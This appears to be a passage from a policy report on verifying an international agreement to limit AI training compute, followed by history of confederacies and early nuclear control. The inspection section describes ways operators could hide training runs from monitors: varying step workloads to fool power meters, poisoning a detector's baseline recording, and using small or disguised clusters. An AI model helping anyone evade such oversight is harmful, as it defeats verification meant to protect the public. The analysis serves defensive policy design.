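At the fastest of these rates, developers could build the equivalent of a 10²⁶ model in less than three years without breaking MIRI's limit. Progress is also uneven. MIRI cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), cut the computing needed about sevenfold. AI systems that automate research could speed up progress further. None of these estimates covers 2026.

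*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain from new methods appears only in large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If so, inspectors would have an easier task, because someone with a few hidden servers would benefit less from new methods than the table suggests.

A council could lower its limit every month to keep up with gains in efficiency, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. If efficiency tripled every year, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, and a cluster that size might be too small to see from space.

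### Inspection methods, from the least to the most intrusive

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, but they studied only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. MIRI would need methods that also work on clusters of a few dozen chips.

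| Method | What inspectors could do now | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Check sales records and monitor factories | Finding chips that are already in circulation |
| Satellites and power records | Spot most large data centres | Spotting small or disguised ones |
| On-site inspection | Count chips and confirm that they are off | Learning what running chips are computing |
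| Sensors and network recorders | Run trials | Devices that work at full scale and that both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | Use some existing features | Protection against a determined state |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Start at once | Evidence of how often they would expose a violation |

**Chip accounting** mostly involves paperwork. A union could track new chips at a handful of sites because few companies make AI chips and their parts, and only three make the high-speed memory. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, more than 60 times as many as Meta used for its 2024 model. Identifying a chip's owner also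 does not reveal its location. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Satellites can look for the missing data centres without anyone's permission. Data centres are recognisable by their cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which are unusual on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for classifying satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Smaller sites look like many ordinary buildings, but they could still break MIRI's limit quickly.

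| Size of cluster in H100s | What an observer sees from outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers on a fairly small building | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

The times come from MIRI and assume fairly efficient use of the chips. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which a satellite would probably miss, could therefore complete a forbidden run in less than two weeks. Electricity records help with large sites, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power all day. The satellite results also don't account for concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state disguised its buildings, nobody could rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They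 call hidden sites the weakest point of compute-based agreements and find that existing proposals focus more on chips that inspectors already know about.

**On-site inspectors** can determine what a building contains, since racks of servers are easy to recognize from inside. MIRI's proposal would give them continuous access to declared sites, supported by tamper-proof cameras. For a suspicious undeclared site, any member could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. That is long enough to stop a computation and erase the records, though officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

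A larger weakness is that the executive council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this procedure, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. An AI union could copy that rule, or at least take away the vote of the member under suspicion.

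**Checks on workloads** have to establish what the chips are computing. Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a regular pattern, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, typically about once a second. Answering users' questions produces a more irregular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on the building's power supply could distinguish the two. In simulations, this method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

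The best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found was to vary the amount of work in each step of training. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small trials, the disguise made training take about two to four times as much computing. That would be a strong deterrent if it held in practice, but they have not tried the method on a real data centre. The meter detects only a regular rhythm, so other work with the same rhythm would also set it off.

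A sensor on each chip can detect much more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering queries. A program that had learned only these permitted patterns flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, even when the operator disguised the training in one of five ways. It also caught all 188 brief switches from permitted work to training, usually within about three seconds. But the model tested had only 168 million weights, about 1/2,400 as many as Meta's.

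An operator could defeat this method by cheating while inspectors record what normal work looks like. The program sets its alarm level from samples of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 permitted ones, the program missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise that first recording closely.

Sensors can also help inspectors check an operator's account of its computing. The operator declares every job, and inspectors rerun a random sample on computers they trust to see whether the results match. They then use the power readings to estimate how much computing the site has done. If the declared jobs account for only 80 per cent of it, the operator has to explain the rest. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit such sensors to existing chips, but the tests for faked code and data are not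 ready.

Other devices would record the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway between a data centre and the outside world that would record traffic for later checks. The design is still schematic. Chips could also keep their own logs, but inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer. MIRI considers two to five years a reasonable estimate for developing chip security that could withstand a state cheating in secret.

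**Whistleblowing and interviews** need no new technology, but they put individuals at risk. MIRI's draft would ban retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A hidden data centre needs engineers, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might report it. But governments can choose loyal staff and could threaten relatives who stay behind. The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews by foreign officials. That may protect researchers from abuse, but few would reveal a secret state project with their own officials in the room.

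### Missed violations and false accusations

Several weak inspection methods can be strong in combination. Suppose a member is cheating and each of six independent inspections has a 30 per cent chance of finding the violation. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 88 per cent.

This result depends on the methods being independent. A government that frightens potential whistleblowers will probably also frighten the people inspectors interview and foreign spies' informants. If those three methods always succeeded or failed together, the union would in effect have four methods instead of six, and the chance of detection would fall to 76 per cent. The 30 per cent chance of detection for each method is only an assumption, since nobody has measured how well most of them work against a state.

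False alarms are a different problem. Suppose the union has 200 declared sites, two of which are cheating, and its test catches 90 per cent of cheating sites but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones.

| | Number of sites | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 2 | 1.8 |
| Honest | 198 | 9.9 |
| Total | 200 | 11.7 |

Only 1.8 of the 11.7 alarms, about 15 per cent, would be true. A union that punished a member after a single alarm would usually punish an innocent one. If it ran a second, independent test with the same error rates on every flagged site, about 77 per cent of the sites that failed both would really be cheating. But a cheating site would then have a 19 per cent chance of escaping by passing at least one test, up from 10 per cent with a single test.

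Continuous monitoring makes this problem worse. Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 10,000 chips had a monitor with that error rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would have to look for patterns across many chips, and an operator who knew which patterns they were looking for might be able to avoid them.

False accusations also do political harm. A government that inspectors have wrongly accused several times can more easily dismiss a true accusation, and a rival might encourage doubtful alarms to get its inspectors into a competitor's laboratory. The union should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look again, and require a different kind of evidence before accusing a government.

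### Two republican devices in AI terms

MIRI's draft applies a form of Deudney's concurrent authority to training, though MIRI does not present it as his idea. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve in writing any training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it began. Either could refuse or demand changes.

This gives each power a check on the other, but the draft does not specify the grounds on which an inspector may refuse, so either power could block the other's companies for commercial reasons. MIRI could accept the deadlock because it wants most development to stop. A union that wanted to allow safe frontier work would need a neutral third team to settle such disputes, as in the licensing example. The threshold is also so low that a university with two servers could reach it in about a week, and two inspectors would have to travel there for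 what might be a minor experiment.

Members could also require joint consent to shut chips down. MIRI mentions, as options outside its main text, kill switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several members keep renewing a licence. A rival could use its kill switch as a weapon, for instance in a crisis over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This would reduce that danger but might let an ally of the violator block a justified shutdown.

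Idle computing power is the equivalent of Deudney's dismantled arsenal. When inspectors cannot tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, MIRI's draft requires the owner to switch them off, and inspectors or cameras would confirm that they stayed off. No member could then use those chips secretly, and if one member openly restarted its chips, the others could restart theirs.

A state could quickly restart its chips. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days. Breakout time, the time a state needs to gain a forbidden capability once it stops complying, would be far too short for diplomacy.

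Members could lengthen breakout time by removing parts. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could take away the high-speed cables and store them in another country. Slower connections would still allow ordinary services. If refitting the cables took two months and the 10²⁶ run another 12 days, the other members would have about ten weeks to respond. MIRI also suggests keeping data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member broke away. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might stretch breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

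Idle chips are expensive, and most become outdated within a few years. Owners would lose much of their investment and press their governments to let them switch the chips back on. The other members would also have to find suitable work for the chips or pay compensation, and MIRI's draft provides for neither. (It does suggest payments to owners who hand over small clusters.)

### What inspectors must see and what members will hide

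Inspectors need very different information to enforce different rules. To enforce a limit on chips, they need to count hardware. To check the size of a training run, they may need only power readings and a record of the jobs. To enforce MIRI's list of approved techniques, they have to read the training code, which is among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. To test what a model can do, they need some access to the model.

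Members will resist inspection more strongly the more useful the information is to a rival. An inspector who copies a model's weights takes away the whole product. Training data may include medical records or state secrets, and a plan of a data centre's defences could help an attacker. MIRI's proposal would let inspectors examine code and data only under supervision and forbid them to remove data or storage devices, but an inspector could still remember a clever training method.

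Baker and colleagues propose using a small, sealed computer to examine an operator's records. Both sides would inspect the computer before use. The operator would then load its records into it, and the computer would report only whether they complied with the rules. This would protect secrets well if each side could be sure that the other had not hidden a back door in the hardware, but nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind and tested it against a hostile state. Power meters are attractive partly because they reveal so little, so an operator might accept one long before it let foreigners read its code.

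MIRI's draft is least convincing on military and intelligence sites. It covers them but allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore have good reason to do so on a military base. If the union insisted on full access, the United States and China would probably refuse to join.

The draft also has conflicting clauses on who may see what inspectors collect. One requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and reveal them only when strictly necessary. Another requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret data centre could not be sure which clause would apply. Smaller members, such as Barbados, would have no comparable right to the information. Unless the two powers chose to share it, these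 members would have to rely on their assurances that neither was cheating.

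## How confederacies of states have held together or failed

Even without inspectors, many earlier unions knew which members had broken the rules. They found it harder to act on that knowledge, especially when the member was strong. We can compare these unions by asking what members owed, who checked, what happened to a defaulter, whether the others could make a strong member comply, and how the union ended.

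| Union | What members owed | What a defaulter faced | Could the others compel a strong member? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1781–89 | Money and soldiers | Reminders | No | The states replaced it with a federation |
| United States, 1789–1861 | Obedience to federal law | Courts, with troops in reserve | Sometimes, by compromise | Civil war |
| Dutch provinces, 1579–1795 | Shares of the cost of war | Collection by the other provinces, sometimes with troops | Not Holland | French invasion and revolution |
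| Swiss cantons, 1815–48 | Troops, money and no hostile alliances | An army of the majority | Never tested; the majority beat seven weaker cantons | War, then a federation |
| German Confederation, 1815–66 | Troops and obedience to the Diet | Occupation by other members | Not Prussia | War |
| League of Nations, 1920–46 | Peaceful settlement and joint sanctions | Trade sanctions | Not Italy | Dissolved after a world war |
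| United Nations, since 1945 | Obedience to Security Council decisions | Sanctions or force | Not a permanent member | Still exists |
| European Union | Obedience to EU law | Fines and withheld funds | Sometimes | Still exists |

### The United States under the Articles of Confederation

The American states fought their War of Independence through a Congress that could not tax. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from March 1781, Congress decided how much money and how many soldiers the union needed, then sent each state a "requisition" for its share. The Articles called the requisitions for troops "binding" (Teaching American History), but the state legislatures had to raise the men and the money, and Congress could not punish a state that failed to do so (Center for the Study of Federalism).

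The states supplied about half the soldiers Congress wanted for the Continental Army. According to a 1790 report by Secretary of War Henry Knox, Congress asked for about 75,800 men in 1777 and got 34,800. In 1781 it asked for 33,400 and got 13,300. These figures leave out the militia, so the states' total contribution was larger.

In 1781 Congress asked the American states for $8 million for the following year. An early Treasury account, reproduced by the online archive Documenting the American South, records payments of $422,161, about 5 per cent.

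| State | Quota ($ thousand) | Paid ($ thousand) | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | 217 | 38 | 17% |
| Pennsylvania | 1,121 | 108 | 10% |
| New Jersey | 486 | 40 | 8% |
| Connecticut | 747 | 54 | 7% |
| Massachusetts | 1,307 | 92 | 7% |
| Maryland | 934 | 42 | 5% |
| Virginia | 1,308 | 36 | 3% |
| New York | 374 | 9 | 2% |
| New Hampshire | 374 | 3 | 1% |
| Delaware, Georgia and the Carolinas | 1,133 | 0 | 0% |

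The Treasury's account understates the contributions of South Carolina and Georgia, which had fed the southern army but had not yet received credit for it. Financial History (2017) puts compliance in 1781 and 1782 at roughly 50 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's figures unless that estimate includes supplies or late payments.

Payments later improved. In 1786 federal officials sent the governors a circular, also in Documenting the American South, with the totals requested and paid since September 1782. Congress had asked for $11.98 million, and by June 1786 the states had paid $3.45 million, or 29 per cent. The $11.98 million appears to include a requisition from August 1786 that was not yet due. Without it, the states had paid about 42 per cent. Even so, after paying for its civil government, Congress had only $39,032 left from two and a half years of cash receipts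 for its other debts. It stopped paying interest on its French loans after 1785 and missed repayments of the principal in 1787.

Whether 42 per cent is a bad result depends on the comparison. Sobel (1999) defends the system, arguing that Congress collected a larger share of what it requested than the states did of their own taxes, or than the new federal government did at first. Dougherty (2001) replies in *Defending the Articles of Confederation* by asking for evidence on whether the states supplied too little of what they all needed. Sobel's comparison suggests that a poor country short of coin would have struggled to pay under any constitution, but it does little to defend the system's record on the unpaid French loans.

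The political scientist Keith Dougherty attributes the shortfall in the states' payments to Congress to the temptation to let others pay. Suppose that each dollar sent to Congress produces $2 of benefits, spread evenly over thirteen states. A state that pays a dollar gets about 15 cents back. All thirteen gain if every state pays, but each would gain more by letting the other twelve pay. If half of the benefit stays in the paying state, perhaps because the army is defending its towns, and all thirteen share the other half, the state gets back about $1.08 and has a selfish reason to pay.

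The record mostly fits this account. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) found, with one important caveat, that states supplied troops more because the army protected their own interests than out of duty to the union. According to Dougherty's *The History of State Compliance* (2000), the states were better able to raise money after the war but less willing to hand it over.

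Distrust made the problem worse. Virginia's governor, Edmund Randolph, complained that every state used the probable default of the others as its excuse (Dougherty 2009, *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*). James Madison likewise argued in 1787 that states willing to pay might all refuse because none trusted the rest (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast 2009, *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*). Good inspection can ease this distrust, but it does nothing about a state that would rather not pay even if the others did.

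*Coercive Powers Amendment* (Ruppert, 2015) traces Congress's attempts to obtain a power to coerce the states. In October 1780 New York's assembly proposed that the army march into any state that fell short and take what it owed, but Congress did not adopt the plan. In March 1781 a committee that included Madison claimed that Congress already had an implied power to enforce the Articles, and proposed an amendment to state that power explicitly. The amendment would have let Congress use its army and navy against a defaulting state, seize the ships and goods of its citizens, and cut off its trade. Madison told Thomas Jefferson that two or three armed vessels would be enough for most states.

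A larger committee, with one member from each state, cut the proposal down to short wartime embargoes that would have applied to every state equally, along with a change in how states earmarked and paid over their taxes, but even that failed. Many Americans already resented the army for taking food, horses and wagons in return for paper that lost its value, and they did not want it collecting taxes too.

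Congress also asked for an income of its own, a 5 per cent duty on imports. This required an amendment, which all thirteen legislatures had to approve. Rhode Island refused, and the request failed in December 1782, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). A second request in 1783 failed when New York would not accept Congress's terms. Rhode Island had paid a larger share of its quota than any other state in the early account, so cost was not its only concern. It could refuse to pay a requisition if Congress misbehaved, but it could not withhold a duty that federal officers collected at the docks. In republican terms, Rhode Island used its veto over twelve other states to defend a check on Congress.

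The Treasury kept accounts showing which states had defaulted and sent them to the governors, but the states disputed what the accounts meant. Nearly every state claimed to have given more than its share during the war, often in supplies for which nobody had kept receipts, and officials were still settling these claims in the 1790s. An AI union could face a similar dispute if a member claimed credit for chips it had switched off before inspections began.

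Congress's lack of money became a security problem in 1786, when indebted farmers in western Massachusetts rebelled under Daniel Shays. Congress asked the states to pay for more troops and received almost nothing. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty, 1999) finds that the states had enough resources to fund a national army. Massachusetts put down the rebellion with a force funded by wealthy citizens, and the alarm helped persuade the states to send delegates to Philadelphia in 1787.

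### Hamilton's argument that enforcement means war

In *The Federalist* No. 15, written to win New York's support for the new US constitution, Alexander Hamilton argues that a law without a penalty is only advice. He says that penalties can be imposed by courts or by armies. Courts can fine or jail people but cannot arrest a state, so a union that makes laws only for its member states can punish a breach only by going to war.

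He did not expect member states to comply voluntarily. People in office resent outside control, and members of an assembly will do things together that each would be ashamed to do alone. Each state would judge every request by its own interests, with little knowledge of what the whole union needed. The first defaults would give other states an excuse to default too, until even the most willing stopped paying.

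Federalist No. 16 considers what would happen if Congress used force against states that failed to pay. Several states would usually be in default at once, so they could band together, and a large state could find allies among its neighbours and perhaps a foreign power. Using force to collect a tax would therefore mean civil war. Hamilton thought the first such war would probably destroy the union, and that a union that never used force would gradually dissolve through neglect.

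Hamilton wanted federal officers and courts to deal directly with individuals. A state legislature could defeat a requisition by doing nothing, or by passing a weak law and blaming poor harvests, but to stop a federal tax collector it would have to obstruct him openly, and its own judges and citizens might object.

A government in an AI union could likewise quietly evade a rule by delaying a licensing law. If the rule also bound companies, and the country's own courts enforced it, the government could evade it only by openly telling a company to disobey.

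Hamilton was campaigning for the Constitution, and he left out penalties stronger than a reminder but short of war. Three years later, Rhode Island joined the new union without any fighting after the Senate threatened its trade. The old Congress could hardly have made such a threat, because it did not control trade and had few other benefits to withhold.

Madison had also turned against coercing states. At the Philadelphia convention he said that using force against a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment. In *Federalist* No. 39 he wrote that disputes over the limits of federal power needed a tribunal to prevent "an appeal to the sword". The Center for the Study of the American Constitution reprints the passage in *Union, Consolodation, and the Federalist #39* (2017).

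### Madison's older confederacies

In *Federalist* Nos. 18 to 20, Madison looked for the same weakness in older unions. The Amphictyonic Council of ancient Greece could fine a city and call on the other members to fight it, but Athens, Sparta and Thebes took turns dominating the rest. When the Phocians farmed land sacred to Apollo, the council fined them and they refused to pay. Thebes and its allies eventually asked Philip of Macedon for help. Philip won, took the Phocians' votes on the council and went on to dominate Greece.

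Madison thought more highly of the Achaean League, whose cities shared laws, weights and money. Rome destroyed it after encouraging its members to leave. His German example is the town of Donauwörth, which the Holy Roman Emperor outlawed in 1607 after a religious riot. The emperor had no army to enforce the order, so he sent the Duke of Bavaria, who kept the town. An AI union that asked a powerful member to shut down a violator's data centres would run a similar risk, because that member might keep the chips.

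Madison chose these cases to support a conclusion he had already reached, and the Greek council was more a religious association than a government. His survey is useful as a collection of ways enforcement has gone wrong, but it cannot show how often confederacies fail.

### The early United States as Deudney's model

Deudney's main historical example of a negarchy is the union that followed. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he argues that the United States between 1787 and 1861 was neither a state nor a system of independent states, because the union had no monopoly on legitimate violence and its members lacked the autonomy of real states. The federal army stayed small, with about 16,000 men in 1860, and the states had their own militias. By this report's definitions, the union was already a federation.

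This arrangement survived one serious test. In 1832 South Carolina declared that federal tariffs would not apply in its territory. At President Andrew Jackson's request, Congress passed a law allowing him to use troops, but it also lowered the tariff. South Carolina then withdrew its declaration, and both sides could claim to have won.

No such bargain held over slavery. Southern states began to secede in December 1860, and eleven eventually left. The federal judge in South Carolina had already resigned the day after Abraham Lincoln's election. Hamilton's remedy depended on local people to serve as judges, marshals and customs officers, and it failed when they sided with their state. The militias that had helped to restrain the federal government became the beginnings of a rebel army. More than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed.

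Scholars disagree about why the union broke down. Mittal and colleagues blame two incompatible ideas of what the union was, rather than the constitution itself. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes a system that broke apart under its own tensions. The difference matters less for Deudney's argument than it may seem, because his system depends on members restraining one another, and they stopped doing so once one group thought the union threatened the basis of its wealth and power. His nuclear union would let members withdraw, which might have prevented this war but would also have left slavery in place.

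### Force among the Dutch, the Swiss and the Germans

Seven Dutch provinces formed the Union of Utrecht in 1579 to fight Spain. War, peace and new taxes needed unanimous consent, and each province collected its own share of the cost, about 58 per cent in Holland's case. When a province fell behind, the others paid first and tried to recover the money later. According to Madison, they sometimes had to send soldiers to collect it. He thought this was possible only because Holland was stronger than the others combined and some provinces were too small to resist.

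The Dutch Republic had no reliable way to enforce decisions against Holland, its richest province. In 1650 Holland dismissed troops that the other provinces wanted to keep. The stadtholder William II, who commanded the army, imprisoned six of Holland's leading politicians and sent soldiers to take Amsterdam by surprise. The attack failed, though the city made concessions. William died a few months later, and Holland left the office of stadtholder vacant for over twenty years. The union lasted until 1795, when a French invasion and a domestic revolution ended it. For two centuries it had depended on Holland wanting it to survive and being willing to pay more than half of its costs.

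The Swiss held together even longer with weaker institutions. Madison, who doubted that they were a confederacy, credited their survival to mountains, fear of powerful neighbours and the modest size of each canton. The cantons fought several religious wars with one another. The treaty of 1815 gave each of the 22 cantons a vote in a Diet and banned alliances that would harm the union or another canton.

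Seven Catholic Swiss cantons formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund, in 1845 after Protestant volunteers attacked Lucerne. In July 1847 a majority of the confederation's Diet ordered them to dissolve it, and in November the Diet sent an army of about 100,000 against them under General Guillaume-Henri Dufour. He won in less than a month, with about a hundred dead across both sides. The Diet also punished two cantons that had refused to send troops.

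The Swiss Sonderbund War of 1847 is the clearest case of a confederacy that used force against its members and won. The majority had far more people and money, its general, Dufour, kept his soldiers under control, and no foreign power intervened in time. In 1848 the victors replaced the old treaty with a federal constitution, so the confederacy enforced its law on this scale only once before it became a federation.

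The German Confederation had the most elaborate procedure for enforcing its decisions on members. Its members, about forty states at first, owed troops and obedience to a Diet in Frankfurt, and the Final Act of 1820 forbade them to leave. If a member defied the Diet, it was given a deadline to comply. If it missed the deadline, the Diet would appoint other members to occupy its territory at the offender's expense. In December 1863 Saxon and Hanoverian troops occupied Holstein under this procedure, because its duke, who was also the king of Denmark, had defied the Diet. Danish soldiers withdrew without a fight.

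The German Confederation failed to restrain Prussia. In June 1866 Prussia sent troops into Holstein, which Austria was then administering. Austria asked the Diet to mobilise the other members' forces, which was less than the full procedure for coercing a member, and a majority agreed. Prussia replied that the Confederation no longer existed and invaded Saxony, Hanover and Hesse-Kassel two days later. It had already allied with Italy, and it defeated Austria within weeks. Prussia then annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel and two other members that had opposed it.

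The vote had been lawful, but small states suffered heavily for taking part in it. For most of the previous fifty years, Austria and Prussia had settled important questions between themselves before the Diet voted. This worked until a disagreement between them led to war.

### The League, Italy and the Security Council

The League of Nations relied on trade sanctions rather than armies to enforce its Covenant. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was deemed to have committed an act of war against all the other members, who were to cut off trade with it. In 1921 the members weakened this rule by letting each government decide whether a breach had occurred.

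Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations, on 3 October 1935. Within four days, the League's Council found Italy in breach of the Covenant. From 18 November, about fifty governments stopped selling Italy arms and certain raw materials, refused it loans and stopped buying its goods. They did not cut off coal or oil, and Britain and France left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

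Britain and France wanted Benito Mussolini's help against Germany and feared a war in the Mediterranean. The United States, which had never joined the League, could have supplied Italy with oil even if the League had embargoed it. In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministers secretly offered Italy much of Ethiopia, and the plan leaked. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions in July. According to Adolf Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. He may have been exaggerating, but the League never imposed an oil embargo, the measure that would have hurt Italy most.

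The founders of the United Nations wanted a body that could act faster than the League of Nations and use military force. The Charter lets the Security Council order sanctions or military action, and Article 43 required members to negotiate agreements to supply it with forces. The great powers could not agree on the size and type of these forces, and no state has ever concluded such an agreement. The Council has instead authorised willing states to use their own forces. It backed an American-led force in Korea in 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings, and another against Iraq in 1990.

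The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can also block any action against themselves. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine.

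Without the veto, the UN Security Council could order war against a nuclear power and might start the disaster it was supposed to prevent. The great powers also would not have joined the UN without a veto. But an AI union that copied it would have no lawful way to punish the United States or China, whose laboratories the union would exist to limit.

### The European Union and members that defy it

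The EU comes closest to using Hamilton's remedy without an army. The European Commission checks whether governments comply, but much of the enforcement comes from private people and companies suing in national courts. Those courts can ask the EU's Court of Justice what EU law means and then apply the answer, so a government that ignores the result is usually defying its own judges.

If a government still disobeys, the Court of Justice can fine it. In 2005 the court ordered France to pay €20 million for failing to enforce fishing rules, plus about €58 million for every further six months of delay. France paid, which shows that a strong member can accept a ruling against it. Budget rules proved harder to enforce. France and Germany had both broken the limit on deficits, but in November 2003 the other finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. The court annulled part of that decision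 the next year, but the governments then loosened the rules.

Poland tested the system by attacking its own courts. Its government set up a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges, and in October 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping it running. The court later halved the daily fine. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from the EU funds it owed the country. After a new government took office in December 2023, the Commission gave Poland access to up to €137 billion in EU funds. The damage outlasted the previous government, and in December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent court and had itself broken EU law.

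Hungary held out longer. The EU suspended about €6.3 billion in December 2022 over corruption and weak spending controls, and Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion of its funds at the end of 2024. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for deliberately evading EU asylum law. Viktor Orbán's government refused to pay, and the Commission again deducted the money from Hungary's funds. At that rate the fines would have reached about €870 million by April 2026, when Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar, who had promised to recover the frozen money.

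In both countries voters, not the EU, removed the defiant government. The lost money probably helped the opposition, though prices, corruption and sixteen years of one ruling party also mattered in Hungary. A government that did not face competitive elections could hold out much longer.

The EU can suspend a member's voting rights only if all the other governments agree that it is in serious breach, and for years Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other. Hungary could also use its own votes as leverage. In December 2023, the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine, the Commission unblocked about €10 billion for Hungary, citing reforms to its courts. The Commission denied any bargain. Orbán let the talks go ahead by leaving the room during the decision.

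The EU's method also depends on having something to withhold. Poland and Hungary receive far more from the EU budget than they pay in, so withholding funds gives the EU more leverage over them than over Germany, which pays in far more than it receives. An AI union could build similar leverage through chips, trade or access to models, but it would have less over the United States and China, which already have most of these things.

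### What so few cases can prove

These unions differ too much to serve as a controlled test. They had between seven and nearly two hundred members, and their rules covered anything from fishing nets to war. Writers also remember best the ones that collapsed dramatically. Weak confederacies can last, as the Dutch union did for more than two hundred years.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that none of these unions used force against its strongest member and carried on as before. Hamilton's reasoning applies to all of them and partly explains the pattern. A strong member can fight back or find allies, so the others must decide whether enforcing the rule is worth a war.

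Most of the older unions also had an outside enemy, which Riker thought was usually needed to form a federation. The Dutch had Spain, the Americans had Britain, and the Germans long feared France. The American states paid more readily while the army was defending them, which suggests danger helped hold the union together as well as form it. The League and the UN, which aimed to include the whole world, had no outsider to fear. They are the nearest precedents for a world confederacy, and neither could restrain a great power by law.

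A shortfall in money also differs from a breach of an AI limit, because a treasury that gets 42 per cent of what it asked for can still pay some of its bills. If members stopped only 42 per cent of forbidden training runs, the union might achieve very little, since one dangerous model could be enough to cause the harm the union was meant to prevent. But a union with a single narrow rule would quarrel with its members less often than one that needed their taxes every year.

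A union that included both the United States and China would have a balance of power most like that of the German Confederation, which Austria and Prussia dominated. Smaller members could vote against one of the two powers only if the other backed them, and even then they would be at risk. Hanover voted with Austria against Prussia in 1866, and Prussia annexed it after winning the war that followed.

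## How international control of dangerous technologies has worked or failed

The older unions had to govern war and taxes in general. Since 1945, governments have more often tried to control one technology at a time, which is closer to what an AI union would do. Their first attempt was the most ambitious, and it failed before the end of 1946.

### What the Americans proposed in 1946

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They first looked for a workable system of inspection, but after seven weeks they concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security. They presented this conclusion in *A Report on the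 International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

Their main reason was that a plant that makes reactor fuel does much the same work as one that makes bomb material, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner meant to do with it. A single uranium enrichment plant of the type then in use might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists, and perhaps even students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. They also thought an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science and not know what new kinds of plant to look for.

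*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reprinted by Atomic Archive, proposed taking the dangerous nuclear work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made bomb-grade material, and do its own research on explosives. Countries could still build power reactors under licence. Inspectors would no longer need to prove anyone's intentions, since any enrichment plant that did not belong to the Authority would be a violation in itself.

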